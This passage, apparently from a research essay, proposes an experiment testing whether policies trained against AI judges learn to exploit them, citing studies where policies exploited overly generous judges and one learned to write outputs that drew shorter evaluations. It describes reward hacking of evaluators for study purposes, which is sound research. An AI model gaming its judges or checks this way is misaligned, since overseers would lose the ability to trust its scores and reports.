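*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robots, supports retraining the policy at each level. It notes that the statistical guarantees of one kind of failure detector hold for a fixed policy but weaken once the policy trains against the detector. Some policies should start from the exploits that worked at the previous level, because the strongest Go adversaries often built on earlier ones. The researchers would also need to record how much the judge actually reasons, since the policy in the Google DeepMind experiment learned to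 write outputs that got shorter evaluations.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) already uses part of this design. It trained a 4B policy against seven flawed judges in turn, on tasks where a program could apply written rules exactly, and used the program's results to measure true quality throughout. Policies exploited judges that were too generous, but errors that preserved the ranking of outputs did no harm. However, the judges differed in the kind of error they made, not in how much computation they used.

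If there is no exact checker, people would have to score the outputs without knowing which judge the policy had trained on. With 400 outputs per condition, they could estimate the share of acceptable ones to within about five percentage points. Four levels with five runs each would take up to 6,400 GPU-days if every run used as much compute as the Meta and Yale runs. That is a lot of compute, but training the final adversary against the nine-round Go defence took 7,337 GPU-days, though on older chips.

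Running the experiment on both mathematics and essays would also test the comparison with games. If extra compute shrank the gap in mathematics, where an answer key gives a definite result, but only changed the exploits in essays, then deep search would owe much of its good record in chess to the fact that chess games end with a definite result too.
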